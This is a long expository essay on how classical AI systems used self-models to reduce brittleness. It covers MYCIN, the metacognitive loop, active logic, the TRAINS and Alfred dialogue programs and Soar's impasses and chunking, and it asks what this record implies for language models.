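# Did self-models make classical AI systems more robust, and what does their record predict for language models?

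## Brittleness, self-models and the test that would settle the question

In artificial intelligence, a self-model is a representation of a system's own reasoning, knowledge, performance or body that the system itself uses. From the 1980s on, researchers built programs and robots around self-models. Some programs stored the steps of their own inferences and searched them for mistakes, and some robots held a description of their own limbs. Many of the builders hoped to cure brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail badly when it meets something its designers did not plan for. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, called brittleness "arguably the single most important problem in AI". Whether self-models helped matters again with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because better self-knowledge might make those more reliable.

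### A medical program outside its range

Much of the early worry about brittleness came from expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, usually as rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician answered a series of questions, and the program matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy (1984) reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN, in its intended use, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

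McCarthy also described a case that MYCIN got wrong. If told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN could not represent this problem because its variables covered only bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no variables for patients, illness or death, so its developers could not have used them to write a rule about how long someone could survive without other care.

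McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. MYCIN had both faults. If a physician entered a bacterium missing from its rules, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it answered "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but much safer than the cholera advice. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) made a similar complaint in *Expert Systems*, that programs of MYCIN's type contain explicit knowledge but often omit its limits. MYCIN could explain its reasoning on request, which helped the physician decide whether to accept its advice. But the program did not use these explanations to check itself, so they do not count as a self-model.

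Not everyone who agreed that expert systems were brittle concluded that they needed self-models. In their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described expert systems as working on a high plateau of competence and dropping off sharply at its edge. In the paper's invented example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases decides that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving systems far broader general knowledge, and they expected this to work without any new kind of control structure.

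### Making brittleness measurable

An anecdote about cholera can show that a program is brittle, but not how brittle. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) defines terms for measuring this. A perturbation is any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects how well the system performs. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance afterwards, so a robust system's performance may drop as long as it recovers. An experimenter can plot performance over time, introduce a change at a known moment, and record how far the curve drops and how long it takes to climb back. The area between two systems' curves measures the advantage of one over the other as a single number. Performance can mean almost anything measurable; Anderson and Perlis list reasoning efficiency, valid inference, task success and average reward,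 among others.

Perturbation tolerance extends McCarthy's idea of elaboration tolerance, which Anderson and colleagues describe as the ease with which a reasoning agent can add and delete axioms, the statements it takes as given. Elaboration tolerance concerns formal, symbolic systems. Anderson and colleagues also wanted to cover robots and learning programs, where the right response to a change might be to recalibrate a sensor or retrain a skill. A system like MYCIN could also have one property without the other. It would show elaboration tolerance if a programmer could add a new bacterium to its rules in a few minutes, but to show perturbation tolerance, the running program would have to recover its performance after the new bacterium began turning up in patients.

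But recovery is an incomplete measure. Anderson and colleagues point out that a change can create an opportunity without lowering performance, for example when a reward appears in a place that the system has learned to avoid. If the system misses the opportunity, its performance curve never dips, so a measure of recovery doesn't detect the failure.

### Where a self-model sits

Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, lay out a system that reasons about itself in three levels:

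Ground level (the world) ⇄ Object level (reasoning) ⇄ Meta-level (reasoning about the reasoning)

On the left side of the diagram, the object level perceives the world and acts on it. The right side repeats this pattern one level up, where the meta-level monitors the object level's reasoning and controls it, for example by making it stop planning, try another method or relearn a skill.

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. All fifteen entrants met a situation for which they were unprepared, and several got stuck on embankments. Here the embankment belongs to the ground level and the steering program to the object level. If the cars had had a meta-level, it might have compared the commanded motion with the actual motion, then checked whether a sensor, a controller or the planner was at fault. Schmill, Oates and colleagues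 conjecture in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* that a car with a model of its own control and sensing might have noticed and diagnosed its failure in this way. A much simpler device, an alarm that sounds when the car stops making progress, might also have given most of the same benefit.

### Four things a self-model can describe

Researchers have used the word "self-model" for representations with little in common, and success with one kind says little about the others.

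Some self-models record the steps of reasoning. Meta-AQUA, a program that tried to explain odd events in stories, stored a reasoning trace of the decisions that led to each explanation. When an explanation failed, as Cox and Raja describe, the program passed the trace to a learning component, which identified the cause of the failure and set goals for what to learn next.

Other self-models describe what a system knows and what its parts can do. Anderson and colleagues worked on a program that moved trains in response to typed requests. When asked to send "the Metro" to Boston, the original version reported only that it could not process the request. The improved version detected that "Metro" was not in its vocabulary and asked the user what the word meant. Such checks can require little computation. In the logic that Anderson and Perlis use, a system can find out what it does not know with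 little more than a search through its stored statements.

A model of performance is usually less detailed, consisting of averages, success rates and running times. Cox and Raja cite Shlomo Zilberstein's work as an example, in which a system keeps statistical profiles of its past choices about how to reason and their results, and uses them to combine its methods. Such a profile can show that results have worsened without showing why.

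Finally, a self-model can describe a system's body or hardware, including where the joints are, how the sensors are positioned and what a motor command will do. Hart and Scassellati, whose work Cox and Raja summarise, built models of a robot's sensors and moving parts and applied the models to getting the robot to recognise itself in a mirror.

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, a systematic review by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), defines metacognition as a system's use of self-models in its interaction with itself. It excludes models of the system's own body because researchers traditionally assign these to the object level. This exclusion is reasonable for a survey of metacognition but would be a mistake in a study of robustness, because worn parts and drifting sensors are among the perturbations that Anderson and colleagues set out to handle, and a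 model of the body may be the most direct way to deal with them.

### The conditions of a fair test

If a team credits a self-model for how well its program recovers from faults, a fair test has to rule out the many other possible explanations.

The starting point is an ablation test, which compares the same system with one component switched on and off. Anderson and colleagues ran one on a simple program that learns to find rewards in a grid, using identical settings and trials for the monitored and unmonitored learners. Without this control, readers have to compare a program that has a self-model with another team's program that lacks one, and the two will also differ in their planners, knowledge and tasks. Shared benchmarks would make such comparisons easier, but Nolte and colleagues found a persistent lack of them.

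Both versions must also have the same ability to learn. In Meta-AQUA, a failure led to a diagnosis, which led to learning. If the version without a trace learns nothing from the same failure, the comparison shows the value of learning, but the value of the trace remains unknown. The control should therefore have the same learning methods and a crude signal for starting them, such as a run of bad results, so that any remaining advantage can be attributed to the self-model.

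Computing budgets raise a similar problem. Cox and Raja discuss planners that keep improving a plan for as long as they have time. Any time the meta-level spends examining such a planner is time the planner could have spent on the plan, so a self-model has to improve the result more than extra planning would. Anderson and colleagues work through an example of this trade-off. A plain system delivers one unit of performance for one unit of resources, while a monitored system delivers two units of performance for ten of resources. With performance worth $1.00 a unit and resources costing $0.10, they put the relative value of the two systems at 1 to 2 in favour of monitoring. That figure leaves out the cost of the resources. After subtracting it, the monitored system is ahead by only $1.00 to $0.90, and it falls behind if resources cost $0.12 a unit. Giving both systems the same computing budget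 avoids having to guess at prices.

The choice of test faults also limits what an experiment can show. Schmill and colleagues criticise "defensive design", in which engineers try to list every way a system might fail and prepare for each. They argue that no list will be complete and that self-models avoid the need for one. But a designer who picks the test faults already has a list, and may have shaped the self-model to fit it, perhaps unintentionally. Success on those faults shows that the designer prepared well, but not that the system can handle faults nobody foresaw, which are the ones that define brittleness. This concern applies to the grid experiments of Anderson and colleagues, who chose the changes themselves.

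*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone else can make that choice. The agent had to infer from sensor readings what a person at home was doing, such as cooking or sleeping. At a random point between days 30 and 50 of the data, the experimenters introduced one of eight types of change. Each type had three levels of difficulty. For example, visitors arrived, the sensors in one room stopped working, or a different person's data replaced the usual inhabitant's. The agent received no information about whether there was a change or what type it was, and its developers learned what the changes were only after the evaluation ended. The same project produced both the agent and the changes, so the separation depended on the developers not knowing the changes in advance. The agent modelled its world but not itself, so the study offers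 a procedure for testing self-models but no evidence about them.

A fair test also has to measure harm when nothing is wrong. Cox and Raja warn that meta-level control can interfere with performance on the ground, and Anderson and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Let D be the number of real perturbations that the monitor detects and V the average value of responding to one. Let F be the number of false alarms and I the average cost of each needless response. Leaving aside the cost of computing, monitoring improves performance only when

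D × V > F × I

If a timely repair helps ten times as much as a needless one hurts, monitoring still does more harm than good once false alarms outnumber real detections by more than ten to one. That could easily happen in a noisy environment where faults are rare. An experiment in which something always breaks will understate the harm from false alarms, so some trials should contain no fault. Others should contain trivial faults, since Anderson and colleagues found that a drastic response to a very small change could make their learner perform worse than if it had not responded.

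### Four views

Researchers disagree about what such a test would find, and their positions fall roughly into four groups.

- Advocates of a general self-monitoring loop believe that one compact meta-level component, which notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place, can make many different systems more robust.
- Supporters of reflection through ordinary problem solving, the approach of the cognitive architecture Soar, think that a system can treat gaps in its own knowledge as further problems and solve them with its usual methods, without a separate component for self-monitoring.
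- Sceptics hold that robustness comes without self-models, from sources such as fast reactions to the world or broad knowledge of it.
- Some roboticists argue that self-models do help, provided that the system can check them against the physical world by acting and comparing the result with its prediction.

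## The case for a general self-monitoring loop

Don Perlis, Michael Anderson, Tim Oates and their colleagues base their approach on how people handle unfamiliar problems. People seldom have a solution ready, but they usually cope by trying again, asking someone or turning to other work. In *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues treat this ability to "muddle through" as the core of human common sense and blame its absence for the brittleness of AI systems. Their remedy is the metacognitive loop, a component that notes anomalies, assesses them and responds to them. Anderson and Perlis described it in their 2005 paper *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*.

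Anderson and colleagues expect a limited number of strategies to handle the vast majority of problems, so the component that holds them can stay small and fast. They find some support for a specialised component in psychology. Patients with frontal lobe damage, for example, have trouble when a word they learned to apply to big things is then used for small ones. This suggests that people rely on dedicated machinery to recover from surprises, though a program might well recover in some other way.

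### Note, assess, guide

In the loop Anderson and colleagues propose, every action comes with a prediction of its result, both for single components and for the system as a whole. The loop also includes general expectations about how the system performs when it is working properly. An anomaly is any departure from these predictions or expectations.

In the note step, the loop compares expectations with observations to find anomalies, such as an action that doesn't have its usual effect, or progress that is slower or faster than predicted. In the assess step, it estimates how serious the anomaly is, what probably caused it and which responses are available. In the guide step, it carries out one of those responses. The loop monitors that response like any other action, so a failed repair counts as a new anomaly. It can then try a different repair, revise its diagnosis, or give up.

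The group's dialogue program shows the cycle at its simplest. The program asks the user a question and expects an answer within a time limit. If none comes, it repeats the question. It treats further silence as a sign that repetition isn't working and asks whether everything is OK. If the user still doesn't reply, it stops expecting an answer in the near future.

*The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, describes a version that designers could in principle attach to any "host", the system that needs protection. The host's designer supplies the initial expectations and a list of corrections that the host can carry out. A module between these reasons with general categories of failure and response. *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, by Cox and Perlis, explains that the module picks the response with the highest expected utility, weighing each response's cost against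 its chance of a successful repair.

### Watching the system instead of the world

Two accidents recur in the group's papers. In one of DARPA's Grand Challenge contests, a driverless vehicle ran into a chain-link fence it could not see. Because it registered no obstacle, it kept trying to drive forward until people had to shut it down to save its motors. In the other accident, controllers told a satellite to turn away from Earth and examine a distant star, but left out the command to turn back. The turn pointed the satellite's communications dish away from Earth, so no later command could reach it. Mission control waited months for the orbit to bring the dish back into position, and Anderson and colleagues count the satellite as lost.

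Giving the vehicle better fence detection and the satellite a rule about its dish would not prevent the next accident, which would involve something else. Anderson and colleagues argue that the world is too large, detailed and changeable to model in full, and that nobody can say in advance which parts of it will matter. The system is small by comparison, and its designers know how to measure its performance. Those measurements will reveal any change in the world that harms performance, and the system need not track changes that have no effect on it. The system still has to observe the world, but it can use anomalies in its performance to decide what to examine.

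The argument is strongest when one expectation covers many causes of failure. The expectation "I should be moving forward" fails whether a vehicle is stopped by a fence, deep mud, an embankment or a broken axle, and the designer need not have thought of any of these. Somebody still has to write the expectations or give the system a way to learn them, but there are far fewer of them than there are things that could stop a vehicle.

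However, a small self-model leaves things out, and some omissions will matter. A monitor that checks only for forward motion won't detect that a vehicle is on the wrong road. The satellite carried out its order correctly, so a monitor that checked only whether each command had succeeded would have found no fault. An expectation of frequent contact with Earth would have caught the problem, but it would also raise an alarm during every planned silence unless the satellite had a record of its schedule. Designers can close such gaps by adding expectations, but the self-model then grows to include more of the world it was supposed to leave out.

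Anderson and colleagues accept part of this. Their cost formula already allows for false alarms, and they admit that the loop can also miss changes that matter. They argue that monitoring still does more good than harm in many settings.

### A short list of responses

Haidarian and colleagues argue that however much a system knows, it will meet anomalies that its knowledge doesn't cover. They are responding to the view that systems are brittle because they lack the wide general knowledge people fall back on, a diagnosis similar to the one behind Lenat's proposal for expert systems. Haidarian and colleagues would rather give the system a few strategies that apply almost anywhere. It can retry, ask for help, ignore the problem, check its data or equipment, make small random changes, start training, abandon the task or shut down.

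They anticipate the complaint that this only "push[es] the problem into another form", since responses that work everywhere sound a lot like general knowledge. They answer that these strategies are few, that people use them constantly, and that programmers can write them down as algorithms. People also have many specialised methods, but they learn those over a lifetime of meeting anomalies, and a system could do the same.

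The list is plausible, but choosing from it takes knowledge of the particular situation, because a general response helps only if it is available and safe at that moment. The vehicle at the fence was in effect already retrying, which endangered its motors. The satellite could not ask for help because the fault had cut its only link to anyone who could give it. Shutting down is safe for a car pressed against a fence but not for an aircraft in flight. Haidarian and colleagues suggest that small random motions would have been better than staying stuck. That is probably true of both machines in their examples, which risked little by moving, but a robot near a cliff or a person should not move at random.

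The group has two replies. The first is that the loop can assign a high penalty to a dangerous response and abandon a response that isn't working. This helps if the designer has estimated the penalties well and the first wrong choice does no permanent damage. The second is that the standard should be modest. Haidarian and colleagues deny that their module is a "magic-bullet intelligence" and ask only that a stuck robot stop wasting effort. Anderson and colleagues say that a system that could move into a safe state and call for help would improve significantly on the state of the art. This modest standard is much easier to defend than another claim by Haidarian and colleagues, that their general categories can accommodate nearly every anomaly a system might face.

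### Trouble without a diagnosis

Much of the loop's appeal is the idea that a system can benefit from noticing a problem even if it never finds the cause. A person whose computer freezes may have no idea why but can still restart it, call a technician or work on paper. Anderson and colleagues argue that a system that detects a problem it cannot explain can similarly get help, experiment or switch to another task. In their grid-world experiments, even a crude loop that could only discard what a learner knew and start again improved recovery from large changes.

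Noticing a problem matters most when the system cannot continue without dealing with it. Anderson and colleagues use the term "barrier perturbation" for an obstacle, such as a missing fact or a contradiction, that blocks further reasoning.

*A Self-Help Guide for Autonomous Systems*, a 2008 article by the same group, gives a more ambitious example, which Haidarian and colleagues retell. The loop monitored a program that played Bolo, a tank game in which fixed gun posts called pillboxes fire on approaching tanks. The program had no plan for hostile pillboxes, and one destroyed its tank at their first encounter. This violated the loop's main expectation, that the tank would survive. The loop compared the tank's successful and failed attempts to capture pillboxes and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. The program had no information about which actions would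 damage armour, so it ranked all its actions by how likely they seemed to do so and tried them in turn until it found that firing at the pillbox worked.

Nobody had given the program that solution, so the example goes well beyond calling for help. But the program lost a tank before it detected the problem, and trial and error does little harm in a game that lets a player start again. The program also used established methods for learning what its actions do, so the demonstration does not show how much of the benefit came from detecting the failure rather than from being able to learn from it.

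### Active logic

Many of the group's programs reason in a formal logic, and a single contradiction can make such a program useless. In classical logic, P implies "P or Q" for any statement Q. If not-P is also true, then Q must be true. A program that believes both that a train is in Boston and that it is not can therefore prove any statement, including that the train is on the moon. Contradictions are also hard to avoid, because facts change, sensors give wrong readings, and no general procedure can confirm that a large and varied set of beliefs is consistent.

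Perlis and his colleagues developed active logic to let a program go on reasoning in these conditions. Each inference takes one step of time, and the program holds each belief at particular steps:

Step i: A, and A implies B
Step i + 1: B

If the program also believes at step i that B implies C, it does not reach C until step i + 2. At any moment it has only the conclusions it has drawn, not everything that follows from its beliefs. It also tracks the time, inferring at each step that the present has moved on by one, so its conclusions can expire. Traum, Andersen and colleagues, in *Representations of Dialogue State for Domain and Task Independent Meta-Dialogue*, give the example of a rule that noon is lunchtime. One step after noon, the program concludes that it is lunchtime, but soon it can no longer draw that conclusion because it no longer believes that it is noon.

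A further rule deals with contradictions:

Step i: P, and not-P
Step i + 1: Contra(i, P, not-P)

The new statement is about the program's own reasoning, and records that these two beliefs clashed at step i. In *Application of MCL in a dialog agent*, Josyula, Fults and colleagues describe a version in which the program then stops using both beliefs and anything it has derived from them. It can reason about which one to restore, as it would about anything else. The same rule carries out the note step of the metacognitive loop, because a violated expectation is a contradiction between what the program expected and what it observed.

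In active logic, the program does this self-monitoring in the same stream as its ordinary reasoning, by looking back at its own recent steps. In *Modeling Time and Meta-Reasoning in Dialogue via Active Logic*, Perlis, Purang and colleagues see this as a way to avoid an infinite regress in which every monitor needs another monitor above it. It also means that the program's own clock counts the time spent on self-examination.

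Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that the rule catches only direct clashes between P and not-P. A contradiction several inferences deep goes undetected until the program happens to derive both sides. They believe such contradictions usually do little harm, which is reasonable for a program that moves toy trains but riskier for one that prescribes drugs. The set of beliefs can also grow very large, and they had not yet built memory limits into their dialogue system.

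### The Boston train

The Maryland group applied its work mainly to conversation, using TRAINS-96, a University of Rochester program that plans train routes with a user. The Rochester researchers had already worked hard on robustness. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, Allen, Miller and colleagues combined statistical correction of speech-recognition errors with error-tolerant parsing and extensive use of the dialogue's context. The Maryland group replaced the program's dialogue manager with one built on active logic.

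Suppose two trains are in Boston and the user says, "Send the Boston train to New York." The program picks one, but the user meant the other and says, "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program treated the "no" as a cancellation and the rest as a new order, so it undid the move and sent the same train again, however many times the user repeated the correction. The improved program sent the other train.

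Traum and colleagues trace a version in which two trains, Metroliner and Bullet, are in Toronto and the user wants one of them to go to Montreal. The program stores each request at several levels, including the literal words, an interpretation that keeps the ambiguity ("a train at Toronto") and a specific command. It has no reason to prefer either train, so it chooses the first on its list and records that the user intends Metroliner to go to Montreal. When the user says "no", it records the opposite. The contradiction rule flags the conflict, and another rule restores the newer belief, that Metroliner should not go. When the user repeats the request, the program again finds two candidates, but it has now ruled out Metroliner, so it sends Bullet. If the user rejects Bullet as well, no candidates remain, and the program asks the user to name the train.

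This is a real use of a self-model, because the program corrects itself by consulting a record of how it interpreted the request. A programmer could have fixed this particular fault more simply, for example with a rule never to choose a train the user has just rejected. The general method is better only if it also catches other misunderstandings. Traum and colleagues list several, one of which also shows the limits of self-monitoring. The user asks for Metroliner, the program correctly sends it, and the user says, "No, send Metroliner." The trains on the screen have colours and no names, so the user may be looking at the wrong one. The program can detect that the exchange makes no sense, but the mistake is the user's, so the program would have to ask questions to find it.

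### The Metro

In the exchange about "the Metro", the problem is an unknown word rather than a contradiction. Josyula, Anderson and Perlis (2003), in *Towards domain-independent, task-oriented, conversational adequacy*, explain how Alfred, the group's later dialogue program, handles it. Alfred finds that a "send" command requires a train and a city, and that it cannot match "Metro" to any train. It suspends the command, searches its stored knowledge for the word, and asks the user about it only if that search fails. It also sets up an expectation of what the answer will contain, so when the user types just "Metroliner", Alfred can read this as a definition of "Metro", learn the new name and resume the command.

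In a longer example from Josyula and colleagues, the first repair fails. Alfred asks which train "Metro" is, and the user answers "Subway". The reply violates Alfred's expectation that a sentence has a verb, but because Alfred is waiting for a train's name, it interprets the reply as "Metro is Subway". It then retries the original command and fails again, since it has no train called Subway either. Alfred asks which train that is, and the user says "Metroliner". Alfred can then link Metro to Subway to Metroliner and send the right train to Boston. It detected that the first answer had not solved the problem because the loop kept monitoring the repair.

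These exchanges are only demonstrations. Traum and colleagues reported only informal tests and had not yet done detailed evaluations with users. The 2003 account of Alfred appeared among a conference's system demonstrations and describes a single example. Neither source reports how often the programs repaired a misunderstanding, misread a "no" or asked a needless question. Needless questions would be a serious problem, because Traum and colleagues observe that users have little patience for repeated confirmations when things are going well.

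The dialogue work also gives less support to a *general* loop than it first appears to. Josyula and colleagues describe Alfred's loop as specific to its task and integrated into its code, and they list a domain-independent replacement as future work. *Metacognitive Guidance in a Dialog Agent*, by McNany, Josyula and colleagues, also describes a loop built into the agent, used to handle pauses in conversation, and leaves experiments with the general-purpose module for later. In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Perlis, Oates and Michael Cox, the creator of Meta-AQUA, wrote that current theories and implementations of metacognition suffer from "numerous problems and lack of detail", and they used Perlis and Oates's own metacognitive loop as one of their two illustrations.

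## The case for reflection through ordinary problem solving: Soar

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented it in *SOAR* as an architecture for general intelligence. When a program built in Soar cannot decide what to do next, it works on that difficulty with the same rules, search methods and learning mechanism it uses for everything else. Soar has no separate component for monitoring itself, unlike systems built around the metacognitive loop.

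A separate monitor can respond only with the strategies its designers gave it, such as retrying or asking for help. If self-monitoring is part of ordinary problem solving, a system can apply every method it has to its own difficulties, including methods it learns later. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, still defend the design on these grounds. In their account, reasoning about oneself differs from other reasoning only in its subject. This is also true of active logic, which reacts to contradictions, whereas Soar reacts when it cannot make a decision.

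### From decision to impasse

Soar rests on the hypothesis that all goal-directed thinking is a search through a "problem space", which consists of a set of possible states and the operators that lead from one state to another. As Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, explain, a Soar program keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. Its working memory describes the current situation and goals. The program then repeats a short decision cycle:

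1. Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, all in parallel. Some rules propose operators, and others compare the proposals.
2. A fixed decision procedure selects the operator that the rules prefer.
3. Further rules carry out the operator, which changes working memory or moves the agent in the world.

Sometimes the rules do not settle what to do next. Soar calls this an impasse, and the architecture determines which kinds can occur. These are the main ones:

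| Impasse | What has happened | What the subgoal looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The rules propose several operators without ranking them | A reason to prefer one |
| Conflict | The rules rank the operators inconsistently | A way to settle the ranking |
| No proposal | No rule suggests an operator | Something to do |
| No way to act | Soar has selected an operator, but no rule can carry it out | Smaller steps with the same effect |

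Soar responds to each impasse by creating a subgoal, which it works on with the same decision cycle. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates a further subgoal below the first. Programs normally use impasses to break a complex action, such as "store the leftovers", into steps, so an impasse doesn't mean that something has gone wrong.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it adds a substate to working memory that records why the program could not proceed. By the definition used here, that record is a self-model, since the program uses a description of its own knowledge to decide what to work on. But the self-model is very small. It might show that two operators are tied, but not why the knowledge needed to choose between them is missing or whether the knowledge behind earlier decisions was sound.

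A Soar program also cannot read through its own rules. In *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, Laird, Pearson and Huffman (1996) argue that if an agent could examine all its knowledge at will, the computation required would become a serious problem as that knowledge grew. Pearson and Laird (2005) hypothesised that agents able to use but not inspect their planning knowledge would cope better with complex environments than systems that revise an explicit theory of the world.

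### From a tie to a new rule

The eight-puzzle, one of the first tasks that researchers gave Soar, shows how an impasse becomes a rule. A player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they match a target arrangement. Suppose the board is two moves from the goal:

| Current board | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 2 □ | 1 2 3 |
| 8 4 3 | 8 □ 4 |
| 7 6 5 | 7 6 5 |

Only two moves are possible: the 3 can slide up into the gap, or the 2 can slide right. Soar's rules propose both, and if no rule ranks them, the result is a tie. Soar creates a subgoal to find out which move is better, copies the board into the substate and tries each move on the copy. Suppose that one of its rules rates a move by checking whether the tile lands in its goal position. Sliding the 3 up puts it in its goal position, while sliding the 2 right moves it out of its own. The subgoal therefore produces a preference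 for moving the 3, which breaks the tie. Soar then discards the subgoal and makes the move on the real board.

It then learns from the episode through a process called chunking. Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result and finds which features of the original situation they tested. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, or chunk, and the result becomes its action. Variables replace the particular objects. In this case the new rule would be roughly:

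If one proposed move puts a tile in its goal position and another takes a tile out of its goal position, prefer the first.

The rule doesn't include the number 3 or the corner, because the evaluation did not depend on them, so it can apply to other tiles elsewhere on the board. Steier and colleagues report that in the actual eight-puzzle experiments, Soar learned rules that carried over to symmetrical positions even though nobody had given it a concept of symmetry.

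The next time Soar faces a similar choice, the new rule fires during the normal decision cycle and there is no tie. *Meta-levels in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, 1986) describes chunking as moving knowledge from a level where it is used slowly and deliberately to one where it is used quickly and automatically. Soar's long-term store of rules then works like a cache of ready answers, so the program has to reflect less often as it gains experience.

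### Slower instead of stuck

Soar's designers wanted missing knowledge to slow a program down without stopping it. The architecture detects every case in which the rules fail to settle a decision, so the programmer does not have to predict where the gaps will be or write the list of expectations that the metacognitive loop requires. After detecting a gap, the program can fall back on general search, trying the available operators on a copy of the situation until it finds a sequence that works.

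R1-Soar provides some evidence for this. It reproduced about a quarter of the functions of R1, an expert system that configured VAX computers. The researchers ran R1-Soar with full, partial and no "search control", meaning rules about which operator to prefer, and did the same with Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms. According to Steier and colleagues, both programs did their tasks with varying amounts of this knowledge. A program that relied on such rules for every choice would have had no guidance where they were missing.

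These runs are the nearest thing to a brittleness test in the early work on Soar, because removing rules is a kind of perturbation. But the researchers removed only knowledge that search could replace. The programs still had the right operators and a correct description of the goal. If an operator had been missing or had stopped having its usual effect, search might not have helped. Search also takes time, and the number of possible operator sequences grows quickly with their length, so a robot in a changing environment may have to act before it finds an answer.

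A program can also respond to an impasse by asking a person for help instead of searching. Golding, Rosenbloom and Laird built one that solved simple algebraic equations and asked for help when it could not choose between operators. The person could recommend an operator or supply an easier problem that illustrated the same principle. If the person recommended an operator, the program verified the advice before using it, which protected it from bad advice. This is more useful than simply calling for help, because chunking stores what the program has learned for the next equation.

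Some gaps are beyond all of these methods. Steier and colleagues acknowledge that Soar had not created completely new ways of representing a task, and that designers had to build in the possible changes beforehand. MYCIN's cholera problem was a gap of this kind, because a Soar version of MYCIN with no concept of death would not have acquired one by searching through combinations of bacteria and antibiotics.

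### Confident mistakes

Pearson writes in *Learning Procedural Planning Knowledge in Complex Environments* that an agent's knowledge in a complex environment "will rarely be complete and correct". Impasses handle incomplete knowledge much better than incorrect knowledge. If one rule recommends the wrong action and no other rule conflicts with it, the decision procedure selects that action and no impasse occurs. In the Soar version of MYCIN, a rule that preferred tetracycline for cholera would prevent a tie, and the program would give its dangerous advice without creating a subgoal.

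The rule from the eight-puzzle example could cause the same trouble. Steier and colleagues point out that a solver of this puzzle sometimes has to undo earlier work to make progress. A rule that favours keeping tiles in place can then lead to the wrong move. Before Soar learned the rule, a tie would have made it look ahead, but now it acts at once. Chunking saves effort by removing occasions for reflection, but when the new rule is wrong, Soar also loses a chance to discover the mistake.

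Some chunks are wrong because Soar used information about its own processing. Steier and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the highest number in a set. It compares the numbers one at a time, keeps the highest so far and finishes when there is nothing left to compare. It detects that it has finished through an impasse, when no more rules can fire. A correct chunk would have to include the reasons no more rules fired, but working these out is computationally intractable, so Soar leaves them out. After finding that 9 is the highest number in one set, it might learn a rule that also picks 9 from a set containing 12. The same problem arises whenever a result depends on the state of the program's own reasoning, so Soar's limited self-knowledge can cause errors.

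These errors are hard to remove because chunking neither changes existing rules nor analyses the contents of long-term memory (Laird, 1988, *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*). Laird's solution leaves the faulty rule in memory, but the program learns to decide differently in situations where the rule would cause a wrong decision. Laird demonstrated this for incorrect rules about which operator to choose and proposed extensions to other kinds of knowledge. The method needs no change to the architecture, but the program still has to find out that a decision was wrong.

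In 1996, Laird, Pearson and Huffman showed how this might happen by combining a system called IMPROV with Instructo-Soar, a program that takes instructions. In their example, a table has a light, a red button that controls the light and a green button that does not. An instructor tells the agent to push the red button to turn on the light. The agent does not know how buttons and lights are connected, so it guesses. It generalises too far, learning that any button on the table will turn on the light, and later pushes the green one.

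The light stays off and no rule proposes a next step, so the agent reaches an impasse. IMPROV treats this as a sign of an error and tries other plans until pushing the red button works. It then compares the successful plan with the failed one to find which operator was at fault. It still has to guess which difference mattered, because the buttons differ in position as well as colour. If it guesses wrong, it may fail again and need another repair. The instructor can shorten the process by telling it to stop before it pushes the green button, by naming the right button, or by telling it to think about colour.

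Laird and colleagues call the detection strategy weak because it can report an error when the agent's knowledge is correct and something unplanned has happened. They accept these false alarms, since the agent's first response is only to make a new plan. Missed errors are a greater concern. The agent detected its mistake because it was left with nothing to do. If the green button had turned on the light and also unlocked the front door, the agent would have reached its goal and stopped, with no impasse to reveal the side effect. A programmer could add rules that compare predictions with results, but somebody would then have to supply the expectations, as in the metacognitive loop. IMPROV also assumes that a successful plan exists, so it cannot decide that a task is impossible and give up.

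### Looking back at earlier choices

An impasse concerns only the present moment. A program that succeeds by a wasteful method may never reach an impasse that exposes the waste, and by the time a bad decision has consequences, working memory may no longer contain the situation that led to it. Later versions of Soar can keep a history. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current design, which has separate long-term memories for rules, facts and episodes. Episodic memory automatically records the contents of working memory over time, and a program can retrieve a sequence of past situations and examine what it did in them.

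The 2025 proposal illustrates this with a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. The robot opens and closes the door for each item. It finishes the job without trouble, but its instructor tells it to do better. The robot retrieves a record of its behaviour and finds that it kept closing the door only to open it again immediately. It imagines having just stored one item with others left, suppresses the action of closing the door, and learns to suppress it in similar situations.

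This robot has a much richer self-model than a program that records only why it is currently stuck. It can examine a decision that caused no impasse and change how it will decide in future. But the instructor detected the problem, and the robot's designers had already given it the knowledge to analyse its own record. Episodic memory gives a program past decisions to examine, but the program still needs a reason to examine them and a way to recognise what was wrong.

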